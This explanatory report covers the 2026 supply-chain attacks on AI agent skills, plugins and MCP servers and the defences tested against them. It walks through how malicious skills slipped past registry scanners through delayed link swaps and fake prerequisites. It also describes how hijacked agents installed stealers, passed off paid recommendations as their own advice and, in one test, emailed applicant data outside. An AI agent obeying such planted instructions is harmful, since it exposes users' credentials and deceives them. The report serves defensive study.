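Local MCP servers and coding agents are harder to confine, because people install them to work with their own files and programs. OX Security advises running such plugins in a sandbox, without access to the whole disk or the command line unless the job requires it. A coding agent often needs the command line but rarely needs the programmer's other projects, saved passwords or SSH keys, so a sandbox can exclude those.

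## How do malicious plugins reach users, and how common are they?

Many plugins reach users through a registry, a public catalogue also called a marketplace or directory. During 2026, attackers got malicious plugins into several registries, and most of the known cases involved skills.

### Publishing, review, installation and updates

Many registries let anyone publish. According to CYFIRMA's *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS* (2026), a developer can list a server in the main MCP registries without proving who they are or passing a security review. The largest community directory, mcp.so, has received more than 19,000 submissions through GitHub issues and doesn't check that the submitter owns the name. When OX Security submitted a malicious test server to eleven MCP registries, nine accepted it. Both CYFIRMA and OX sell security products.

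Registries that review plugins often rely mainly on an automatic scanner, which checks the submitted files for malware or suspicious instructions. The result applies only to those files as they were on the day of the scan. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* reports that the company Orca Security found a marketplace for coding-agent skills that scanned a skill when its author created it and again when it reached certain levels of popularity, so an attacker could change it between scans. The attacker could also make the skill gain popularity faster, because the marketplace counted installs without requiring a login.

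Users choose plugins by name, description, install count or GitHub stars (public bookmarks), and sometimes an agent chooses for them. The security company Island studied a group of fake skills and MCP servers that delivered malware through GitHub repositories, which store a project's code and its history. In its tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found malicious repositories on their own while looking for a new tool. An agent could then treat the attacker's description as genuine documentation and pass the installation instructions on to the user.

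Red Hat (2026), a software company, explains that a skill in a Claude Code plugin can call a command, which runs a script, which contacts an MCP server, all with the user's full permissions and without separate approval for each step. Red Hat also warned that someone who reinstalled a plugin would get whatever code was in the main branch of its repository at that moment. A malicious change there would reach everyone who installed the plugin afterwards.

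Plugins are also becoming easier to move between platforms. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and the maker of Cursor published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for packaging skills and MCP server settings, on August 6, 2026. Developers and attackers no longer have to repackage a plugin for each platform that adopts the format.

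### Fake prerequisites in OpenClaw skills

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer, with access to files and the command line. It was called ClawdBot and then Moltbot before it became popular under its present name in early 2026. Its users get skills from a registry called ClawHub, where at first anyone with a new GitHub account could publish, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw Supply Chain Attack*.

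OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, found that attackers had published 28 malicious skills between January 27 and 29, and its count eventually reached 386. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives a total of more than 230 by February 1. Koi found 341, and VPNCentral later reported 1,184. The totals probably differ mostly because the researchers counted at different times and in different places.

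The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading bots, social media tools and video summarisers. Many used a fake prerequisite: their instructions said the skill would not work until the user or agent installed another program, which was malware. People who use such tools are accustomed to installing one program to make another work, and an agent has little reason to doubt a setup step.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes several versions of the attack. On Macs, the malware was often Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords and other private data. Some skills sent the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram. Others kept the download instructions on an outside page, so the attacker could change the malware without editing the skill. A few scheduled a task on the computer that kept the attacker's connection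 open even after the user deleted the skill.

Squatting was common too. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill named clawhub that was disguised as the registry's own tool for managing skills. The skill disappeared on February 3, but Snyk found a variant called clawdhub1 that already had nearly 100 installations.

ClawHub responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, and a scanner called ClawScan, and it blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious. Unit 42 then examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills still available. Two of them targeted users of the trading site TradingView and had the same kind of fake prerequisite as hundreds of the early skills. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. JFrog had publicly identified a third skill in March, and users could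 still download it in mid-May.

The other two skills worked without malware. One offered financial advice to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and instructed the agent to recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher kept the list of about 60 products on an outside server and could change it at any time. This resembles the travel plugin that hides the cheapest fare, except that the agent presents the recommendation as its own advice. The last skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought the token at the lowest price before giving the agents any.

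OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On June 1, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills as well.

### AIR's test skill

Some OpenClaw attackers had hidden their malware behind a link. In June, the security company AIR tested how far a skill could get using the same method. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) checked AIR's account against the traces the experiment left on GitHub.

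AIR's researchers, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, wrote a skill called brand-landingpage that interviewed users about their brand and built them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. They said the preparation took less than an hour. The skill contained no malicious code. It instructed the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link, to treat that documentation as authoritative, and to spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new and changing product. The only problem was that the link's address belonged to AIR instead of Google.

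To get people to trust the skill, the researchers then submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, where it was accepted after a few days. Anyone who found the skill there would see the stars, although they had been given to the collection as a whole. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, all rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR so the company could count the agents it had reached. A criminal's script could have read files or entered a company's internal systems.

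AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) notes that nobody else has confirmed this number, and that AIR used the same article to promote a skill marketplace it was about to launch. The method is better supported, because three weeks earlier Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh. It concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep changing the package until it passes.

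The experiment also ran a stranger's script on the agents of real people, a risk that Iqbal and colleagues had avoided in their audit.

Anthropic's documentation already warned that a skill that fetches outside pages is risky because the pages can change after someone has checked the skill. That warning leaves users to guard against the risk themselves. The GitHub collection still contained brand-landingpage when Hoppe published his article on September 23, three months after AIR had revealed what it was.

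### A clean copy that turned malicious

A month after AIR's experiment, an attacker was using a similar delay on skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how a GitHub account named karli-paperclip copied the entire project of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with a set of skills, on July 2 and published it under a nearly identical name. By July 5 the copied skills were on skills.sh, and they were harmless because nobody had changed them yet.

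On July 11 the attacker added a malicious setup guide. The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task, and the agent opened the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide presented the attacker's version as the only supported one and had the agent download and run a program. That program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud and database logins, and coding agent settings, and sent what it found to the attacker. Some of the skills referred the agent to another skill that used the guide, so a reviewer who read only one of those would have found no harmful command.

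The skills appeared on the registry's trending list in July, and by August 2 the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, noticed them late on August 1 while preparing a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* says that people who had already installed the skills had to delete them themselves. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, along with hundreds of empty names that somebody seemed to have reserved for later.

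The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the malicious skills lasted 22 days. This is only one attacker, but the thefts used much the same program and the same server, so the difference probably has more to do with how closely people were watching each registry.

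### Plugin4Shell

Version pinning should prevent this kind of switch. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and records its commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of that exact code. The agent then installs the reviewed version even if the author has since published a newer one. Pinning an earlier version would have protected users of postmark-mcp.

In September AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked what they had received. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could give different code a name identical to the pinned version's fingerprint. Git, the program that fetches the code, gave the name priority over the fingerprint, so the agent installed the attacker's code and reported that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had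 a different bug with the same result.

The malicious code could then reach the user's files, passwords and company systems. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace a plugin that someone had installed months before, without the victim doing anything.

However, the attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that a marketplace had already accepted. AIR acknowledges that GitHub rejects names that look like fingerprints, so for the three agents other than Gemini CLI, the attack needed a plugin hosted outside GitHub. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents" refers to everyone running the flawed software. The number who also had a suitable plugin installed must have been smaller.

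Gaining control of a repository may not be hard, though. AIR also reports the takeover of repositories behind 925 skills already in use, which it says affected 134,000 agents. Like the 26,000, these are the company's own figures. It also says customers of its marketplace and filtering product were safe from Plugin4Shell.

AIR built working attacks in May and reported the flaw in June. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when Constantin wrote on September 21, four days after AIR's announcement. Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program, and directed users to Antigravity.

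A marketplace could not have repaired this by reviewing plugins more carefully, since the mistake happened on the user's computer after the review.

### "Improved" skills for Claude Code

On November 26, AIR published its next discovery, a real attack it named TrojanPony that had been running since July. Someone had published "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents, including ponytail and andrej-karpathy-skills.

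The copies did everything the originals did. Zahn explains in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that installing or using one also started a genuine updater for Notepad++, a well-known text editor. The updater had a valid digital signature, but the signature didn't cover a malicious file that the updater loaded from the same folder. That file made Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software in Windows, ignore certain folders, and then installed a program called MopsStealer. This program remained active after restarts and could download further parts, including one that stole passwords and other login details.

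AIR's count of 487 refers to affected GitHub repositories, not individual malicious skills. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) breaks down the count, and ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains where some of the repositories came from.

| Type of repository | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving copies of the malicious skills | 413 | Copied from the attacker's originals |
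| Fake PC version of the game *GTA VI* | 51 | Bots made 50 of the copies |
| Legitimate projects | 20 | All belonged to one developer, whose GitHub login token the attacker had stolen |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 | Published to attract downloads |

In the 20 legitimate projects, the attacker also added an automatic task that sent stored passwords and keys to a Telegram chat. These projects were useful to the attacker because of their existing reputation, and one had 3,300 stars. Five other malicious repositories had 2,482 stars in total, but the researchers suspected that somebody had inflated the number.

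Deleting the attacker's original account did not remove the copies that other accounts had made. On November 29, Zahn found that skills.sh still listed a fake ponytail skill, with an install command and passing marks from the Gen, Socket and Snyk scanners.

### What share of skills is malicious?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from less than 0.2% to 17%. Unit 42 reports the highest, which comes from the antivirus company Bitdefender's examination of OpenClaw skills in the platform's first weeks. The lowest comes from academic researchers who confirmed that 157 of nearly 100,000 skills were malicious. Trent cites that result alongside a much higher one from Snyk. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports a count by ESET, another antivirus company, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) summarises one by Unit 42.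 The AI software company Airia did its own count for *Skills are the new supply chain. The marketplace is not ready* (2026).

| Who counted | Skills examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | Malicious skills | About 17% |
| Snyk | Published skills | At least one critical issue, such as malware, prompt injection or exposed passwords | 13.4% |
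| Airia | 46,316 from ClawHub and GitHub | Malware, or the author's own login details left in the skill | 10.7% |
| Unit 42 | Nearly 50,000 OpenClaw skills | Instructions or code that could carry out an attack in several stages | About 5% |
| ESET | 900,000 from public repositories | Suspicious skills | About 2.8% |
| ESET | The same 900,000 | Skills blocked as malicious | About 0.3% |
| Academic researchers | Nearly 100,000 | Confirmed malicious skills | About 0.16% |

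All of these except the academic researchers sell products or services that protect against such threats. Their counts may still be right, but these companies have little reason to choose a narrow definition.

Estimates of how common malicious plugins are depend heavily on the definition used. ESET's figures differ by a factor of about eight depending on whether they include suspicious skills. Airia's 10.7% combines thieves with careless authors who published their own passwords and may be the main victims of that mistake. Snyk found some kind of security flaw in more than a third of skills. Even a strict definition leaves difficult cases, such as the financial adviser that earned commissions. Unit 42 counted it as malicious, but a scanner that looks for stolen passwords would not flag it.

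The measured rate also depends on the registry and the date. Skills are so easy to publish that one determined attacker can change the rate for a whole registry. A single account uploaded 677 of the 1,184 malicious OpenClaw skills in VPNCentral's report, and one attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157 malicious skills the academic researchers found. Without that attacker, the researchers' rate would fall below 0.08%. Bitdefender sampled ClawHub when the rate was probably near its highest, before the registry had added scanners and removed the early malicious skills.

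VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) analysed 35,878 skills submitted to the service. That figure counts all the skills analysed, not just malicious ones, and the sample isn't a random selection of what people install. Some people submit files that worry them, which would raise the malicious share, while routine submissions from a registry would lower it. Relying on submissions also misses some files, such as the TrojanPony files, which nobody had submitted to VirusTotal as of late November.

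Scanner mistakes can distort the rate even when the sample is good. Suppose 157 of 100,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 157 malicious skills and about 998 harmless ones, so 86% of the flagged skills would be harmless. The apparent rate would be almost 1.2%, more than seven times the true rate. Real scanners also miss malicious skills, as Trail of Bits and AIR demonstrated, and The Hacker News reports that scanners often disagree. Counting only confirmed cases avoids false alarms but leaves out undetected malicious skills.

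The two narrowest counts, 0.16% and 0.3%, are therefore the best available guide to how many published skills are deliberately harmful. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some malicious skills go undetected. At the 0.3% rate, a user who installed ten skills at random would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

Over the first half of 2026, the number of skills that ESET blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to more than 3,000, and the number of suspicious ones grew from about 10,000 to more than 25,000. Part of the growth may come from better detection or from the rapid increase in skills of every kind, so the risk of picking a malicious one has not necessarily grown fivefold.

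None of these rates applies to MCP servers. Nine of eleven registries accepted OX's test server, which shows how easily an attacker could publish a malicious one, but not how many have done so. CYFIRMA cites an assessment of more than 1,800 MCP servers in which over 30% had at least one exploitable vulnerability, but this figure measures careless programming rather than malice.

### From downloads to victims

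One popular malicious skill can do more harm than a registry full of malicious skills that nobody installs. Install counts are an unreliable measure of how many people a skill has reached. The 1.7 million installs of the fake Paperclip skills are a total for the whole family, and Zenity says it doesn't know how many people were affected.

The number of users must be much lower than the 1.7 million recorded installs. Individual skills in the family had install counts of nearly 300,000. The skills came from one repository and referred to one another, so a person who installed the whole set would have added several installs to the total. If everybody did that, the 1.7 million would represent fewer than 300,000 installations of the set. One person or automated system can also install the same skill repeatedly, and Orca's findings show that an attacker may be able to fake installs.

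Not every real installation led to a theft either. The skills were harmless before July 11, and for most of the time after that, the malicious guide took effect only if the agent had to set up Paperclip. Someone who used a skill only to plan work on an existing Paperclip installation might never have triggered it.

Agents that reach malicious instructions often follow them. Vaughan describes a test of 2,826 malicious skill files in which about 96% of attacks succeeded on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Shaikh and Montaruli measured a much lower rate, 22.9%, for poisoned tool descriptions. The two tests used different agents and attacks, but it is plausible that malicious skills succeed more often, because agents load skills in order to follow them.

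## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Some defences try to stop the model from following malicious instructions, and others limit the damage if it does. Approval windows depend on the user noticing a bad request, and signed code depends on the publisher being honest.

One example conversation can be used to compare them. Suppose a user with a mail plugin and a flight plugin types, "Ana has emailed me her dates for Lisbon. Find the cheapest flight and send her the details." Four things could go wrong:

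- A stranger's email in the inbox tells the model to forward the user's password-reset messages.
- The flight plugin's tool description tells the model to include recent emails in the search request.
- The mail plugin sends its developer a copy of every message, as postmark-mcp did.
- The flight plugin returns an invented $149 fare with a link to a fake payment page.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that come from web pages, emails and tool replies. They can also add a filter, often a small model, that removes or flags suspicious text before the main model reads it.

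Training has made attacks much less likely to succeed, but it hasn't stopped them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

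Even a 0.5% success rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. With 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a message that fails once will often fail again, but attackers can also learn from their failures.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against an attacker who learns. A model wrote an injection, saw how often it worked, and tried to improve it over six rounds. It had no access to the agent's model or to the defence. These are the results for eight setups with GPT-4o-mini, where the fixed attack is a standard message that never changes:

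| Defence | How it works | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan, partly using a model as judge | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
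| Progent | Permits only the tool calls that a policy allows | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive values came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance and tracks data | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard seemed to work perfectly until the attacker adapted to it. It also removed so much harmless text that the agent completed a third fewer tasks. Defences that restrict the agent's actions held up better, although some of the researchers who tested them had developed one of them, ROPE.

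GPT-4o-mini is an old model and easy to fool. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded only about 2% of the time with no added defence, so a better model can help more than a filter. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against 949 attacks and none succeeded, but they warn that stronger attacks might.

The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. An injected item on a to-do list doesn't have to look like an attack. The Lisbon request is fairly safe in this respect, and much safer than "Deal with my inbox", because it names each action and leaves only the details to Ana's email.

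Training and filters may stop the stranger's email and the flight plugin's request for emails. They can't stop the mail plugin's secret copies, because the model never sees them, or the $149 fare, because it contains no instruction to detect.

### Limits outside the model

After their 2023 audit, Iqbal and colleagues recommended that platforms plan for malicious plugins. They suggested that platforms host the plugins' code, restrict each plugin's permissions as phones do with apps, run plugins separately, and enforce their own rules.

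OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed after review, but the plugins ran on their developers' servers, where OpenAI couldn't see every change. Hosting the code would let a platform review each update before users received it, but hosting without review isn't enough. The npm registry hosted the code of postmark-mcp and still distributed the malicious version.

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do. A mail plugin that can only read couldn't forward the password-reset messages, but it couldn't write to Ana either. Letting it write only to Ana would allow the task and prevent the theft. Many plugins have much broader access. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which users allowed to access all their projects, public and private, instead of selected ones.

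Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen login. After a user links an account, the plugin usually holds a token, a code that gives access to whoever has it. A stolen token stops working when it expires. The NSA criticised MCP for recommending, but not requiring, that tokens expire and be replaced. MCP's July revision improved logins, so this criticism may be partly out of date. Expiry doesn't stop a plugin from abusing its token while the token is valid.

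Typed parameters limit what the model can send. A flight search needs two cities and a date, so a platform could reject a request that contains anything else, including the text of an email. However, the plugin's author chooses the parameters, so the platform has to refuse unnecessary text fields when it reviews the plugin. The NSA also recommends checking that each value is a sensible size and suits the task.

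Lists of allowed destinations limit where data can go. The NSA recommends sending outgoing connections through a proxy, a program that can block all addresses except approved ones. Such lists have failed when strangers could also use an approved site. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an attacker can still have it put stolen data in an ordinary-looking message.

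### IsolateGPT

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner later helped build a system that separates plugins from one another. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, gave each plugin its own model, memory and environment. A central hub receives the user's request and controls every exchange between plugins. It would handle the Lisbon request roughly like this:

1. The hub's planning model reads the request and decides that it needs the mail plugin, with help from the flight plugin.
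2. The hub starts the mail plugin in its own environment and gives it the request, with the user's permission.
3. The mail plugin's model finds Ana's dates and asks the hub for a flight search. It doesn't contact the flight plugin directly.
4. An ordinary program checks that the message has the agreed format, such as two cities and a date.
5. The user approves the exchange. The dialog includes a warning if the exchange wasn't part of the hub's original plan.
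6. The flight plugin's answer comes back through the hub, with another format check and another request for approval.

The checks in steps 4 and 6 don't use a language model, so an injected instruction can't talk them into accepting the wrong format.

Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT with two ride-hailing plugins. The malicious one, Quick Ride, contained an instruction for the model to add $10 to every fare from its competitor, Metro Hail. This worked on an ordinary system that kept both plugins in one context. In IsolateGPT, the instruction reached only Quick Ride's own model, and the hub compared the fares in a separate environment, so Metro Hail's fare stayed the same.

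In another test, the user told a medical plugin about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight. The ordinary system passed the medical details to the travel plugin. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first, and when the user refused, the travel plugin received none of the stored personal data. The user then had to type in the details needed for the booking.

The researchers also ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. On the ordinary system, 20.2% succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission dialog, and every dialog included a warning, so an attack could succeed only if the user ignored it. Because all 1,598 cases were attacks, the test didn't measure how often harmless requests would trigger the warning.

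IsolateGPT completed as many test tasks that needed plugins as the ordinary system did, but it was slower.

| Type of request | Ordinary system | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One plugin | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several plugins | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several plugins that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time taken by about three-quarters of requests. The measured times don't include the time a person would take to read the dialogs, because the test software approved them automatically. IsolateGPT also cost about 1.85 times as much to run. It was an unoptimised prototype, and Wu and colleagues expected that keeping the plugins' environments running between requests would make it faster.

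IsolateGPT doesn't try to prevent attacks within a single plugin. A stranger's email could still hijack the mail plugin's own model, which can both read and send messages. The only protection left is that IsolateGPT asks the user before sending any email.

The researchers published their code and worked with LlamaIndex to offer it as a ready-made package for developers.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, addresses attacks within a plugin by choosing the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, it builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. With the Lisbon request, it would work like this:

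1. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that finds Ana's email, extracts the dates, searches for flights, selects the lowest fare and sends the details to Ana.
2. Separate software runs this program and calls the plugins.
3. When the program needs the dates, a second model reads Ana's email and extracts them. This model can't use any plugins, and the planning model never sees the email.
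4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it.
5. Before each plugin call, the software checks the labels against a set of rules and blocks the call if it breaks one.

A malicious email can't add a step to the program, so it can't make the agent forward the password-reset messages. It could still supply a wrong date. If the program contained a choice, such as searching for a hotel only if Ana needs one, the email could also influence that choice.

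The rules in step 5 are hard to write. A rule that keeps all email data from the flight plugin would also block the dates, so the rule would have to allow a date from Ana's email but not the rest of its text.

CaMeL has the best security results of the defences in *AutoDojo*. The adaptive attack succeeded against it between 0% and 1.8% of the time, depending on the model. But CaMeL also stopped models from completing many harmless tasks, even models newer than GPT-4o-mini. The share completed fell from 77.2% to 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 89.5% to 38.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

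One reason is that the planning model has to write its program without seeing any of the plugins' replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of each reply to the tool descriptions, as CaMeL's developers had done. Unexpected replies are also a problem. If Ana's email says the dates are in an attachment, a program that doesn't open attachments will fail.

CaMeL seems to reduce the performance of stronger models less. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the strongest two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

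CaMeL also makes agents more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a typical task used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer. A run on 17 tasks cost $5.40, or $11.57 with an extra consistency check. Most of the $5.40 was spent on the planning model, which had to write long programs covering the screens the agent might encounter.

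### Gaps in CaMeL, and its successors

CaMeL trusts tool descriptions, so the flight plugin's instruction to include recent emails would reach the planning model. The data rules might block the resulting request, but only if somebody had written a suitable one. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents Tool-Guard, a defence designed for poisoned descriptions. When there was no attack, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

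CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a co-worker a summary of job applications. One agent read the applications from a database that also contained a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

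In the main test, running CaMeL on each agent cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Making the agents also send instructions and data to each other separately cut it to zero, but lowered the agents' success rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

The results also depend on how well the rules suit the task. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that use the command line, and it had almost no effect on the attacks. Progent lowered task success by 64% to 75% on three of four models. Only a specially trained model measurably improved security. These conclusions apply only to the paper's own adaptations of the two systems. But Ma and colleagues also found that Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 46.7% to 6.7% on more open-ended tasks.

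Newer research systems are designed to keep most of CaMeL's security while completing more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes one that lets the agent decide its next step as it goes. It completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL, but only CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks. Argus, described in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), checks the agent's actions in the computer's operating system, where the wording of an injection makes no difference. In that paper's tests, CaMeL stopped almost as many attacks as Argus but completed considerably fewer tasks.

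CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's program before any plugin runs. For example, it can reject a program that might send money to a recipient named in an untrusted message, then return it to the planning model for correction. This avoids stopping halfway through a task, but the check may also reject safe programs.

The defences in commercial products, such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and Claude Code's auto mode, are generally less strict.

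### What survives in the Lisbon conversation

| Measure | Stranger's email | Flight plugin asks for emails | Mail plugin copies messages | Fake $149 fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model or filter | Often stops it | Often stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Permission to write only to Ana | Stops the forwarding | No effect | Stops it only if the mail service enforces the limit | No effect |
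| Flight search limited to two cities and a date | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| IsolateGPT | The user must approve the email | The user must approve the exchange | No effect | No effect |
| CaMeL | Stops the forwarding | Stops it only if a data rule covers it | No effect | No effect |

The mail plugin is hard to stop because it has a good reason to receive the messages. If the platform enforces the limit on recipients, it can check only the address the model supplied, and the plugin can add another afterwards. The mail service receives the final message, so it could reject the extra recipient.

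None of these measures stops the fake $149 fare, because the user chose the flight plugin, the plugin is supposed to return fares, and $149 is a valid price. CaMeL's program would select the lowest fare as planned. IsolateGPT would stop the plugin from changing a competitor's fares, but the plugin could still return false fares of its own.

A platform could reduce this risk by comparing fares with another source, or by allowing payments only to sellers it has verified. The second option would also exclude honest sellers that the platform hadn't yet checked.

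### Asking the user

A confirmation request helps if it shows the important details and the user can judge them. "Send your password-reset email to this address?" is easy to answer if the address is unfamiliar. When Invariant Labs attacked Cursor, the approval window hid the stolen key, so even a careful user could have clicked "allow". With the $149 fare, the window would have to show which company receives the payment, and the user would have to know that it isn't the airline.

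Many security researchers expect users to approve every request, but the experiments with hostile plugins provide little evidence of whether they do. Croce and South assumed that ordinary users would approve the weather plugin's requests. Wu and colleagues counted how often a dialog appeared but did not measure how people responded to it.

A high approval rate wouldn't show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, someone who approves every request is right 99.9% of the time but catches no attacks. A useful study would have to include malicious requests and measure how many of them users refused.

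The same example shows why frequent approval requests are a problem. A user who has seen hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to read the next one carefully. IsolateGPT tries to reduce the number of requests by letting users approve some exchanges in advance and by automatically checking simple data, such as dates. It still asks before actions the user can't undo, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

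The NSA warns that approval can also become outdated, because an MCP server can often change without the user having to approve it again. Platforms could cancel the approval whenever a tool description changes, but they would still miss a change to the program on a remote server.

### Signing, pinning and inventories

A digital signature shows who published a plugin and that nobody has altered it since. It would help users tell Postmark's own code from an outsider's copy, if they knew which signature to expect. But it doesn't show that the publisher is honest. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version with the same key as the earlier ones.

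The NSA recommends signing individual MCP messages too, with an expiry time so that an attacker can't record a valid message and send it again later. This protects messages from outsiders, but a hostile flight plugin could still correctly sign a reply containing the $149 fare.

Version pinning protects users from later changes, as long as the agent checks that it received the pinned version. Pinning doesn't help if the first version was already malicious, and it can delay security fixes. It also doesn't prevent changes to a program on the developer's server or a page that a skill opens through a link.

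An inventory of an organisation's plugins and their versions is most useful after somebody discovers an attack. A company with a good inventory could have found and removed its copies of postmark-mcp quickly, but some of its messages would already have leaked. The NSA also recommends scanning networks for MCP servers that employees installed without permission.

### What official bodies and platforms ask for

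Much of the MCP guidance that the NSA (2026) released on May 20 applies ordinary security practice to plugins. The NSA advises organisations to separate tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, and to run MCP servers locally for private information. It also advises them to sandbox each tool, treat its output as untrusted even if they have vetted the tool, and record every call, including the exact data sent, so that they can investigate later. It recommends caution with security products made for MCP because these are still immature. The NSA does not estimate how many attacks its measures would prevent.

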